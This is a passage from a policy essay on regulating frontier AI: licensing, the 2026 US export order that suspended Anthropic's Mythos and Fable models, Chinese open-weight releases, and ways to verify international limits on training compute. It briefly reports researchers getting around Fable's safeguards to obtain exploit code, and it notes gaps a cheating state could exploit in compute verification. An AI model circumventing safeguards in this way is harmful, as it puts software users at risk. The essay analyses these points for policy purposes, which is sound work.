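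The first is an American company with a closed model. It applies for a license because it wants to sell to American businesses, and the examiners find the hacking skill. The authority approves the model for software makers and security teams, and postpones general access until the company has better safeguards. If criminals later get around those safeguards, the authority can order the company to fix the problem or switch the model off. The license works well here, except that the company's own staff have been using the model since training ended.

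Another American company plans to publish its weights. It also has offices, bank accounts and executives within the authority's reach, so it applies for a licence. The authority can refuse, or let the company sell access while keeping the weights private. Once the authority allows publication, it has no further control over the model. Examiners should therefore test the model with its safeguards removed, because users will be able to remove them too.

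The third model comes from a Chinese developer, which uploads the weights without applying to anyone. It may not need a license, since Epoch AI estimates that training the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 took less than 6 percent of the 10^26 threshold. If the third model exceeds the threshold, the authority can keep it off American cloud services and out of products that American companies sell. Law-abiding businesses will comply, but a criminal can download the weights from a foreign site and run the model on rented computers abroad.

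| | American closed model | American open-weight model | Chinese open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the authority test it before release? | Yes | Yes | Only if the developer cooperates |
| Can it stop the first release? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can it withdraw the model later? | Yes | No | Only from American hosts and businesses |
| Can it stop a criminal from using a private copy? | There is none, unless somebody steals the weights | No, once the developer has published | No |

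If the Chinese model appears while the American closed model is still waiting for general approval, criminals will have a tool that many ordinary companies can't legally use to test their defenses. Early access for defenders reduces this problem, but a hospital or a small software firm may not be included. The authority would need to watch foreign releases as closely as its own applicants, and reconsider its restrictions when an equally capable model became available for download.

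## The 2026 US restrictions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

While Congress was still drafting licensing bills, the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two frontier models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third. It relied on export law and private requests, and the restrictions ended within four weeks.

### From voluntary testing to an export order

Federal testing of unreleased models began as a voluntary arrangement. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in August 2024 with the testing center now called CAISI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the center later renegotiated them to suit the new administration. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then.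 Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that examiners could measure what a model could do as well as how often it refused.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, led officials to want more than this. The Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, quotes Senator Mark Warner as telling a hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours during a government test. Warner attributed this account to the head of the National Security Agency (NSA).

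President Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity in May, but he called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks had telephoned him that morning to warn that voluntary review could become de facto licensing. The two legal scholars were more worried about having no process at all. They predicted that the White House would then have to improvise in an emergency.

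Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the NSA uses a classified test of hacking skill to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days, down from 90 in the draft, before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

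On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to vetted security organizations. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to every foreign national, including those among its own employees. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, as it announced in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

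The two sides disagreed about how serious the danger was. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Sacks said this made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models had found the same flaws and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it named the models and described the test, whereas the government gave no details of its concern in its letter.

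### Why one letter could stop a closed model

A closed model is easy to switch off because every request goes through servers the developer controls. The government needed only a legal way to make Anthropic do it.

Export law gave the government a fast way to act. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a license for a certain kind of export. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule requires. Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented because it applied to foreign nationals everywhere. The order could cover foreigners inside the United States because the "deemed export" rule treats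 releasing controlled technology to a foreign person there as an export to that person's home country.

It is much less clear whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three things the government might control.

| What the government controls | Who loses access | How well export law fits |
|---|---|---|
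| The weights | Foreign employees of the developer | Best, but customers never receive the weights, and some of those employees may be needed to fix the problem |
| Dangerous outputs, such as attack code | Foreign users who ask for them | Arguable, because the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items |
| Any use of the model | All foreign users | Worst, because the rules have not traditionally covered remote use of software |

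The letter used the broadest option. Rozenshtein, writing three days after the order, found the legal basis plausible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, published after Bloomberg had made the letter public, is more skeptical. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied to people from every country. It also treated access to the model as a "release" of technology, although users see only its answers, not its weights or source code.

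The deemed-export rule exempts compiled programs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them. It is therefore hard to see why a chatbot's answers should count as a controlled release because a rival can use them to extract the model's abilities through distillation, as Commerce could argue. The review's argument seems stronger, partly because it addresses the actual letter.

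Doubts about the order's legality did not slow the shutdown. Anthropic could obey and argue later, or keep serving foreign customers and risk criminal penalties while a court considered the order. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, but the Commerce Department withdrew the order a week later.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that a developer now needs the government's permission to release a frontier model. That fairly describes what happened to a closed model from an American company, but the same letter would have achieved little if Anthropic had already published the weights.

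### How the models came back

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some American organizations. The Al Habtoor Research Centre says there were more than a hundred and that officials did not disclose how they chose them. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter against the Amazon technique. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models, prompt warning of serious ways around its safeguards, and computing power for joint research.

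OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June, but the government asked for a limited start, so the company began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. No public order required OpenAI to wait, but two weeks earlier it had seen what could happen to a company that did not cooperate. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not expected officials to approve each customer or to limit the launch to about 20 partners. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making "this kind of government access process" the long-term default. The administration cleared the model for a broad launch on 8 July.

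At the start of August, the administration finished the voluntary framework required by the June order and kept it private. A White House official told Axios that the framework was not classified, but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The White House announced no agreements after its 4 August meeting with developers, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), but Nolan reported that the companies present had accepted the arrangement.

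Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either term. During the government's 30-day review, the developer would have to limit its own employees' access and keep detailed logs of who used the model. This goes further than the release licenses that ignore internal use. But the framework leaves out open models, so an American developer that publishes its weights faces less scrutiny than one that can still switch its model off.

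The autumn releases were similar, with broad access to a guarded version and limited access to hacking capabilities. On 1 September Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The same day, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had delayed GPT-6 Astra because the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own framework. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra went first to a limited set of organizations, with wider access due within days. OpenAI's explanation does not mention a government review. Because the federal framework is private, outsiders cannot tell how much of this caution was the companies' own choice.

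Other governments had less influence. The UK's AI Security Institute depends on developers' goodwill for pre-release access. Anthropic declined to let it test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to a Financial Times report cited by Ticong (2026) in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The institute did get a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 later in the autumn.

### GLM-5.2 and the case for futility

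Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 on Saturday, one day after the order, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. The centre adds that researchers have since found that the model can match Mythos at finding software flaws. For people who think control is futile, this was strong evidence, because a foreign rival had apparently supplied a capability the day after the US government banned it.

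Training a frontier model takes much longer than a day, so GLM-5.2 must have been nearly finished before Commerce sent its letter, and the timing of its release proves less than it seems to. The release is evidence of how close Chinese developers already were to the frontier, but how close depends on how well the model performed.

More than a hundred cybersecurity executives, including leaders from Adobe and Nvidia, also doubted that Mythos was exceptional. They wrote to the administration that it was "quite good" at finding and weaponizing flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks", the Al Habtoor Research Centre reports. In their view, the restriction did little to slow attackers and took a useful tool from defenders. They wanted the model back, so they had some reason to play down its danger. Anthropic wanted the order lifted at least as much, yet it maintained that Mythos 5 could find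 and exploit flaws more effectively than any other model. (A company selling the model would say that too.)

The British and American government tests of GLM-5.2 support Anthropic on this point. They found that its cyber skills at best matched those of closed models from February. That puts it behind Mythos Preview, from April, and Mythos 5, which was even newer.

The claim that GLM-5.2 matched Mythos may still be true of some tasks. Anthropic's tests of the Amazon report showed that weak and strong models will both find a flaw if it is easy enough, so testing them on easy flaws does not show which is stronger. Mythos Preview stood out for building complete attacks on its own, which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could do about five months later. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 148 days after Mythos 5 came out, and the model matched Mythos 5 in British tests.

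The nearest closed-weight rival, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was closer to Mythos Preview in capability. OpenAI reported in June that Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, was competitive with Mythos Preview, then less than three months old, on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. But Sol did not produce a complete attack on Chromium or Firefox by itself. The administration could hold Sol back as well, since OpenAI is also an American company.

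The June order delayed public access to the capability by at most the 18 days it was in force, since a ban's delay lasts only until the ban ends or rivals catch up, whichever comes first. A ban could have lasted about eight times as long before a comparable open model made it pointless. Anthropic's decision to give Mythos 5 only to vetted partners probably delayed access longer, because it kept the model's full hacking skill from the public for the whole five months. The episode supports the premise that others soon copy a new capability, if "soon" means within months, but it does not show that copying defeated the June order.

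The complaint that the order hurt defenders is stronger. A security researcher quoted in R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reviewed the findings and thought Amazon's researchers had asked only what "normal defenders would ask". She said that if the government's goal was defense, it had undermined that goal. For two weeks, the order kept Mythos 5 even from the organizations Anthropic had vetted to use it for repairing software.

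### Secret standards and official discretion

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only", because companies have seen what happens to those that refuse. He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but he objects that the president decides in secret which models the public may use and who gets them early. An administration could, for example, name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee.

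The suspicion of favoritism was plausible. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk. The two were still in court over this when Commerce sent its letter. Rozenshtein reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. Its request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that officials were worried about more than one company. But OpenAI received a request before launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw a product already on sale.

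The power to refuse was the only part of a proper licensing scheme that the government clearly had in June. The US and British governments had both reviewed Fable before its release, according to CEPA, a think tank, so passing a test gave Anthropic no protection. The government also did not explain clearly what the company had to do to get the controls lifted. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Lutnick said publicly that the two sides had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, but another developer could not learn from that statement what to change in its own model.

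Sam Altman disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", although OpenAI had largely cooperated. Anthropic did not object to a government veto in principle, but asked for one based on a statute and technical facts. Conner wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. The bills pending in December would put a power of this kind into law. This criticism is the most persuasive of the readings because it holds whether or not the danger in June was real. If officials can shut down a model fast enough to help in an emergency, they can also punish a company before anyone can check their reasons.

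### What the episode tests

The order partly supports the premise that a regulator cannot bar a general-purpose model's harmful uses without losing useful ones. Officials were worried about hacking, but Anthropic's customers lost the model for everything else too. Anthropic's narrower solution was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. It stops the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases and sends blocked requests to a weaker model, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. A developer that keeps the weights can therefore separate harmful uses from useful ones to some extent, with some false alarms.

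Such safeguards can improve quickly. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its rules on hacking, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent of requests and Astra refused 91.5 percent.

The episode also suggests that a regime should not be judged only by whether it prevents a capability. The restrictions did not stop anyone from eventually getting comparable hacking skills, but they changed how Anthropic guarded Fable and how OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6. Officials also secured a promise of earlier access to Anthropic's models. The public learned much less, mainly from the companies, leaks and the press.

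The episode provides little evidence about whether companies can restrain themselves. Transformer notes that one official told Axios the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. OpenAI agreed to wait only after the government had shown its power. But a few weeks' delay did neither company lasting competitive harm, since both were still in the leading group in November.

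The order lasted 18 days, which is too short for a laboratory to move, so it did not test whether strict rules drive development abroad. Foreign customers reacted sooner. At the G7 summit in France that month, Canadian and French leaders worried about depending on American companies that Washington could cut off without warning. Soon afterward, the Canadian firms Cohere and Bell announced a partnership to run AI entirely from data centers in Canada.

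## Whether states can bind one another

The June order took two American models offline but didn't affect Z.ai, which published GLM-5.2 the next day. For a limit to hold everywhere, governments would have to accept it together. The premise about states is that they can't make such an agreement hold, because a state would break it once restraint hurt its interests, and the others couldn't tell. The two reasons are connected, since a state that expects to get caught has less to gain from cheating.

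### Agreements that were expensive to keep

The first reason, in Koonin's words, is that "nations comply when compliance is cheap and defect when it is not". Besides the climate accords, he cites the chemical and biological weapons conventions, which members have repeatedly violated, and efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which worked only where the United States and its allies kept up pressure on particular states.

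The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is his best example. After signing it, the Soviet Union expanded a secret weapons program until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. But the convention has no inspectors, so the case shows what can happen when nobody checks compliance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the convention lacks formal verification and that states have notoriously violated it.

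The climate accords are weaker evidence. The Copenhagen accord was not binding, and the Paris agreement lets each country choose its own target and sets no penalty for missing it. Kyoto did have binding targets, and Canada left in 2011 instead of meeting its target.

States have kept agreements that required large sacrifices. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed more than 1,800 missiles, over twice as many as the United States. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and checked what left it. This is evidence against Koonin's view that authoritarian states' compliance is unverifiable and therefore optional. The treaty lasted three decades before it failed in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

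Koonin could reply that these missiles had become less useful, so the states that gave them up lost little. But he could say this about nearly any treaty that states have kept, which makes the claim hard to test. A more useful version is that a state weighs what it would gain by cheating against what it would lose if caught, and that a treaty can change both. Members of the Montreal Protocol, which phased out CFCs, agreed not to trade in them with non-members, so countries that stayed out lost that trade. When scientists traced new emissions of one CFC to eastern China in 2019, the Chinese authorities cracked down and emissions fell again.

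AI is harder to restrict by treaty than refrigerants because it has military value. A closer precedent is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped battleships when admirals considered them the decisive weapon. Japan gave notice of withdrawal in 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The treaty slowed an arms race for over a decade but failed to prevent one. Nuclear nonproliferation has a better record. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

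### What an inspector could see, count and stop

Koonin considers AI development harder to detect than even a biological weapons program, which might need large trials on animals or people, or a campaign to vaccinate the state's own population before an attack.

His comparison treats AI as one activity, but training a frontier model and running a copy of a finished one look very different to an inspector.

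| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Training a frontier model | Running a copied model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can an inspector see? | Enrichment plants, reactors, test explosions | Little, because a weapons laboratory resembles a vaccine laboratory | Data centers that draw hundreds of megawatts | Almost nothing |
| What can an inspector count? | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium | Very little, because organisms multiply | Advanced chips | Nothing useful, because copies are free |
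| What can a government intercept? | Nuclear material and centrifuge parts | Orders for dangerous DNA | Chips and the machines that make them | Access through hosting companies |

Frontier training is closer to nuclear weapons than to biological weapons in how easily it can be inspected, but a copied model is harder to police than a pathogen. Inspectors would therefore have something to check under an agreement that limits large training runs, but almost nothing under an agreement that nobody will misuse existing models.

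Chips are even easier to track than plutonium in one respect, because they can be counted exactly. A large reprocessing plant may separate eight tonnes of plutonium a year, much of it dissolved in acid, and a 1 percent measurement error could hide the loss of 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs. On the other hand, weapons-grade uranium has few civilian uses, so finding it in the wrong place is strong evidence of a weapons program. Finding a hidden chip is weaker evidence of a violation, because the chip might only be used to answer customers' questions.

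Koonin adds that AI is weakening the controls on biology. Companies that make DNA can check orders against a database of dangerous sequences, but AI can help design new sequences that the database doesn't contain.

### Checking a limit on training

Under an agreement to cap training compute, each state would first declare its large data centers, along with their operators, power supply and chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency also starts with declarations, and checks whether they are correct and complete. Iraq showed why completeness matters. Before 1991, the agency regularly inspected the nuclear material Iraq had declared, while Iraq secretly worked on enrichment, partly at the same site.

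To check that a declaration is correct, inspectors can visit the sites, read the power meters and count the chips. Checking that it is complete is harder. Satellites and electricity records can reveal large sites that a state left off its list. To find smaller ones, inspectors would have to start from the factories' output: if a state has received 500,000 advanced chips and inspectors can find only 480,000, it has to explain the other 20,000. This should work for chips made after the agreement. For chips sold earlier, inspectors would depend on companies' sales records, which can be badly misleading, as they were when TSMC unknowingly made dies for Huawei.

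Inspectors couldn't watch every server room, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes to exclude sites whose chips are too few or too weak for a large training run. Inspectors would first visit each site, and continued monitoring would confirm that it still qualified. The proposal is most vulnerable to training distributed across many excluded sites.

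The remaining sites can't shut down, because they also do valuable work that the agreement permits. Inspectors therefore need to know what the chips are computing, but no company or army will hand over its weights and training data. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, published the first detailed solution, which works roughly as follows. (Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model.)

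1. At intervals, each chip records a "hash" of the weights in its memory. A hash is a short code computed from a file. It changes if anyone alters the file, but it doesn't reveal the contents.
2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the weights at many points along the way.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and read the hashes. For each one, the developer must produce a training record that leads to weights with the same hash.
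4. In a data center that both sides trust, inspectors rerun a few randomly chosen stretches of the training. If the record is honest, each saved set of weights leads to the next. The inspectors learn how large the run was, and the secrets stay in the building.

Random checks can detect a forbidden run even when it uses a small share of a state's declared chips. If the state secretly uses a share *q* of them, *n* checks will all miss the run with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. With 1 percent of the chips involved, 300 checks would catch the run about 95 percent of the time. This only works for chips that inspectors know about, so Shavit's scheme also requires monitoring of the chip supply.

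Arms inspectors have solved a similar problem. At Votkinsk, the Soviet Union was still allowed to make a long-range missile whose first stage resembled that of a banned one. The Americans installed an X-ray machine that showed enough of each canister's contents to tell the two missiles apart without revealing the missile's full design.

The AI version of that machine is unfinished. Repeating a training run rarely gives exactly the same numbers, because chips may do the additions in a different order. Inspectors therefore have to accept small differences, which a cheat might exploit. Cryptographers can in principle prove facts about a computation without revealing it, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that earlier work of this kind did not hide a model's architecture, which developers often treat as a trade secret. Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because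 a model being trained this way spends much of its time generating answers, which from outside looks much like serving customers.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends using six methods together, so that a state would have to defeat all of them. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. A secret program that needs hundreds of engineers is hard to hide because any of them might object to it and report it.

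Governments could begin declarations, satellite searches, power metering, chip counts and interviews now, because these need no new equipment. Checking a chip's location needs new software more than new hardware. Tamper-resistant logs, trusted monitoring devices and a shared data center for reruns still have to be built, and experts then have to test them by attacking them. Until then, states could verify a rival's computing capacity fairly well, but its use of that capacity much less well.

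### How large a run could stay hidden

The IAEA decides how often to inspect partly by asking how long a state would need to turn diverted material into a bomb. It counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb, and for separated plutonium it aims to notice a loss within about a month. For AI, the corresponding time is how long a forbidden run would take on hidden chips:

time in seconds = training compute / (hidden chips × 4 × 10^14)

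This uses the same rate of useful work per H100 as the earlier estimates.

| Hidden H100s | What that number represents | Largest run in a year | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Two servers | 2 × 10^23 | 5 years | About 5,000 years |
| 760 | The threshold in the November US chip rule | 10^25 | 38 days | About 100 years |
| 7,000 | A 10-megawatt site | 9 × 10^25 | 4 days | 11 years |
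| 50,000 | Roughly the number of chips in the alleged Megaspeed smuggling | 6 × 10^26 | 14 hours | 19 months |

A satellite analyst could easily overlook a 10-megawatt data hall in an industrial district. An analyst with only imagery and power data would therefore miss training runs of nearly 10^26 FLOP, about California's threshold for a frontier model. With good chip accounting, the size of the largest run that could be hidden depends on how many chips are unaccounted for.

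The lower the cap on training compute, the stricter verification must be. If an agreement limited runs to 10^27 FLOP, inspectors could lose track of several thousand chips and still have years to notice. If the limit were 10^24, a state with 760 missing chips could finish a forbidden run between two quarterly inspections. Better algorithms make verification harder. If they become three times as efficient each year, a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP two years from now could match what takes about 10^27 today.

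### Proposals for an agreement

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitors those above 10^22. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to move into a monitored facility. According to the table, 16 H100s would take five years to reach the 10^24 cap, so a cluster small enough to stay outside these facilities could not break the ban quickly.

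The cap is also less than a fifth of what Epoch AI thinks Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. The treaty would end frontier training as companies now practise it, and inspectors would have to find nearly every small cluster in the world. It also restricts research into more efficient training. This closes a real gap, since Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, found that limits on chips would not do much to slow such research. But satellites cannot detect ideas, and a government that policed them would have to intrude on ordinary academic work. Whether that intrusion is reasonable depends almost entirely on how likely one thinks the catastrophe is.

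The historian Niall Ferguson also wants arms control. According to Koonin's summary of Ferguson's paper for the Hoover Institution, Ferguson considers the races between companies and between superpowers dangerous enough to justify a rapid move to a US-China détente built on limits to AI. His model is the Cold War. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their numbers of missile launchers, which satellites could count, but they did not limit the warheads on each missile, and both sides soon added more. A cap on the number of chips has the same weakness if each chip does more every year.

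The historian and former diplomat Philip Zelikow, former Google head Eric Schmidt and two co-authors doubt that arms control is a good template. Their *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies assess threats together and develop countermeasures with private companies. A great advantage of this plan is that it needs neither China's consent nor inspectors in Chinese data centers. But to know what an enemy's best AI could do, the coalition would need equally good AI of its own, and building it would give rivals another reason to hurry.

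Koonin wants agreements about a few specific uses: weapons that kill without meaningful human control, AI that designs biological or chemical weapons, and AI attacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons. His models are the Chemical Weapons Convention and international screening of DNA orders. By his own account of verification, most of these promises would be almost impossible to check. An inspector who examines a drone can't rule out that its owner will later install software that lets it fire by itself.

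These agreements may survive even though most are hard to verify, because states would give up little by keeping them. No government benefits much if a rival's early-warning system malfunctions and reports an attack. DNA screening is easier to verify, since an inspector can place a test order for a dangerous sequence and see whether the company fills it. Across all four proposals, the agreements states could most easily accept do the least to slow frontier development.

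### US-China talks in 2026

Governments have so far agreed on much less than any of these treaties. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical, though the White House calls AI "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term.

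Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes, and Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

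Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This agreement is broader than President Biden and Xi's statement of November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer, because neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). It resembles the narrow promises that Koonin favors, and Bessent defended it on similar grounds, saying that it had nothing to do with competition. In the same interview, he called the American lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

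The incident channel may matter more, if people use it. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements do not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert. A modest channel can accompany a larger agreement, as when Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial nuclear test ban that August. But in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

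Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the United States and China still disagree about chips and export controls. They expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their talks are some evidence that rivals can agree on something about AI, but not yet evidence that they would accept a limit that requires them to give something up.

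### China's draft export controls

China has begun to restrict AI exports for its own reasons. On 16 October its commerce and science ministries published a draft list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. Of the 40 additions, 23 concern AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve the military, critical infrastructure or core government work. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that the commerce ministry described the revision as routine and not directed at any country.

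The proposed controls have large exemptions. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they would apply when a company deploys a restricted model overseas, but not when foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would also be exempt, and new open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing procedure.

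For now, the main channel by which AI spreads remains open. State-affiliated media announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration required for open releases and overseas licensing, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than three weeks after the draft appeared. Foreign customers can also keep using Chinese models online and could train their own models on their answers.

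Even a simplified licensing procedure, if the final rules keep it, will give officials in Beijing a regular occasion to delay or refuse a release. Trivium China, a research firm, had earlier discussed reports that the commerce ministry was consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls, which could change how Chinese companies release their weights. The ministry says one of its aims is to prevent misuse, but it also has reasons to approve most releases, since free models help Chinese developers gain users and influence abroad.

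If China stopped its companies from publishing their strongest models, people who now wait months for a comparable open model would have to wait for Amazon or another slower developer. Criminals would lose a source of powerful tools, and so would universities and small firms.

Such a restriction would also suit an international agreement unusually well. Suppose the United States and China promised not to let their companies publish the weights of models above a certain level of hacking skill. Neither would need inspectors in the other's data centers, because anyone can see and test a published model. A government could still leak a model anonymously and deny responsibility. The agreement would not slow either country's own development, so they would give up less than under a cap on training. Its weakness is that a single violation would be permanent, since the other side could retaliate but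 could not get the copies back.

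## What delay is worth if diffusion cannot be stopped

A ban on publishing dangerous weights would last only until somebody broke it or a developer outside the agreement caught up. Export controls and licenses have similar limits. Under the fifth premise, a regime works only if it prevents the capability it aims at, so all these measures fail. The premise would be right if the time gained were useless, but defenders can use it to repair software, screen DNA orders and prepare for attacks, even if they often don't.

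### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, called this time the "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). It begins when people can clearly foresee a capability, which may be before the capability first appears in a frontier model, and ends when the capability is widely available. During this period, defenders know what criminals will soon be able to do.

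Toner focuses on fixed levels of AI skill, such as enough to help a novice hack a power grid. Reaching any such level takes less hardware every year. She compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She therefore rejects any attempt to keep such skills from terrorists indefinitely, but she also criticizes supporters of open models who reject it too and propose no other defense.

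Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by postponing wide availability, for example by keeping the newest models closed for a while. They can also learn of a danger sooner through forecasts, which restrict nobody, and through trials that measure how much a model helps a novice.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and co-authors, describes what defenders might do with the time. It distinguishes measures that change what AI systems can do, or who can use them, from measures that help society cope. Measures of the second kind help people avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. For example, the police could deter criminals from locking a hospital's files for ransom, the hospital could repair its software, and backups would let it recover from an attack. Bernardi and co-authors propose a cycle in which a society identifies a risk, chooses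 its responses and puts them into effect. They call the capacity to do this resilience.

Toner accepts that adaptation could fail. Several threats could arrive at once, or a new technique could suddenly make models people already have much better at hacking.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would put most of the effort into defending what criminals might attack. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a model often can't recognize a harmful request because it lacks the context. Someone who asks for a persuasive email may be planning a sales campaign or a fraud. Mail filters, safer browsers and staff training protect people from the fraud no matter how the criminal wrote the email.

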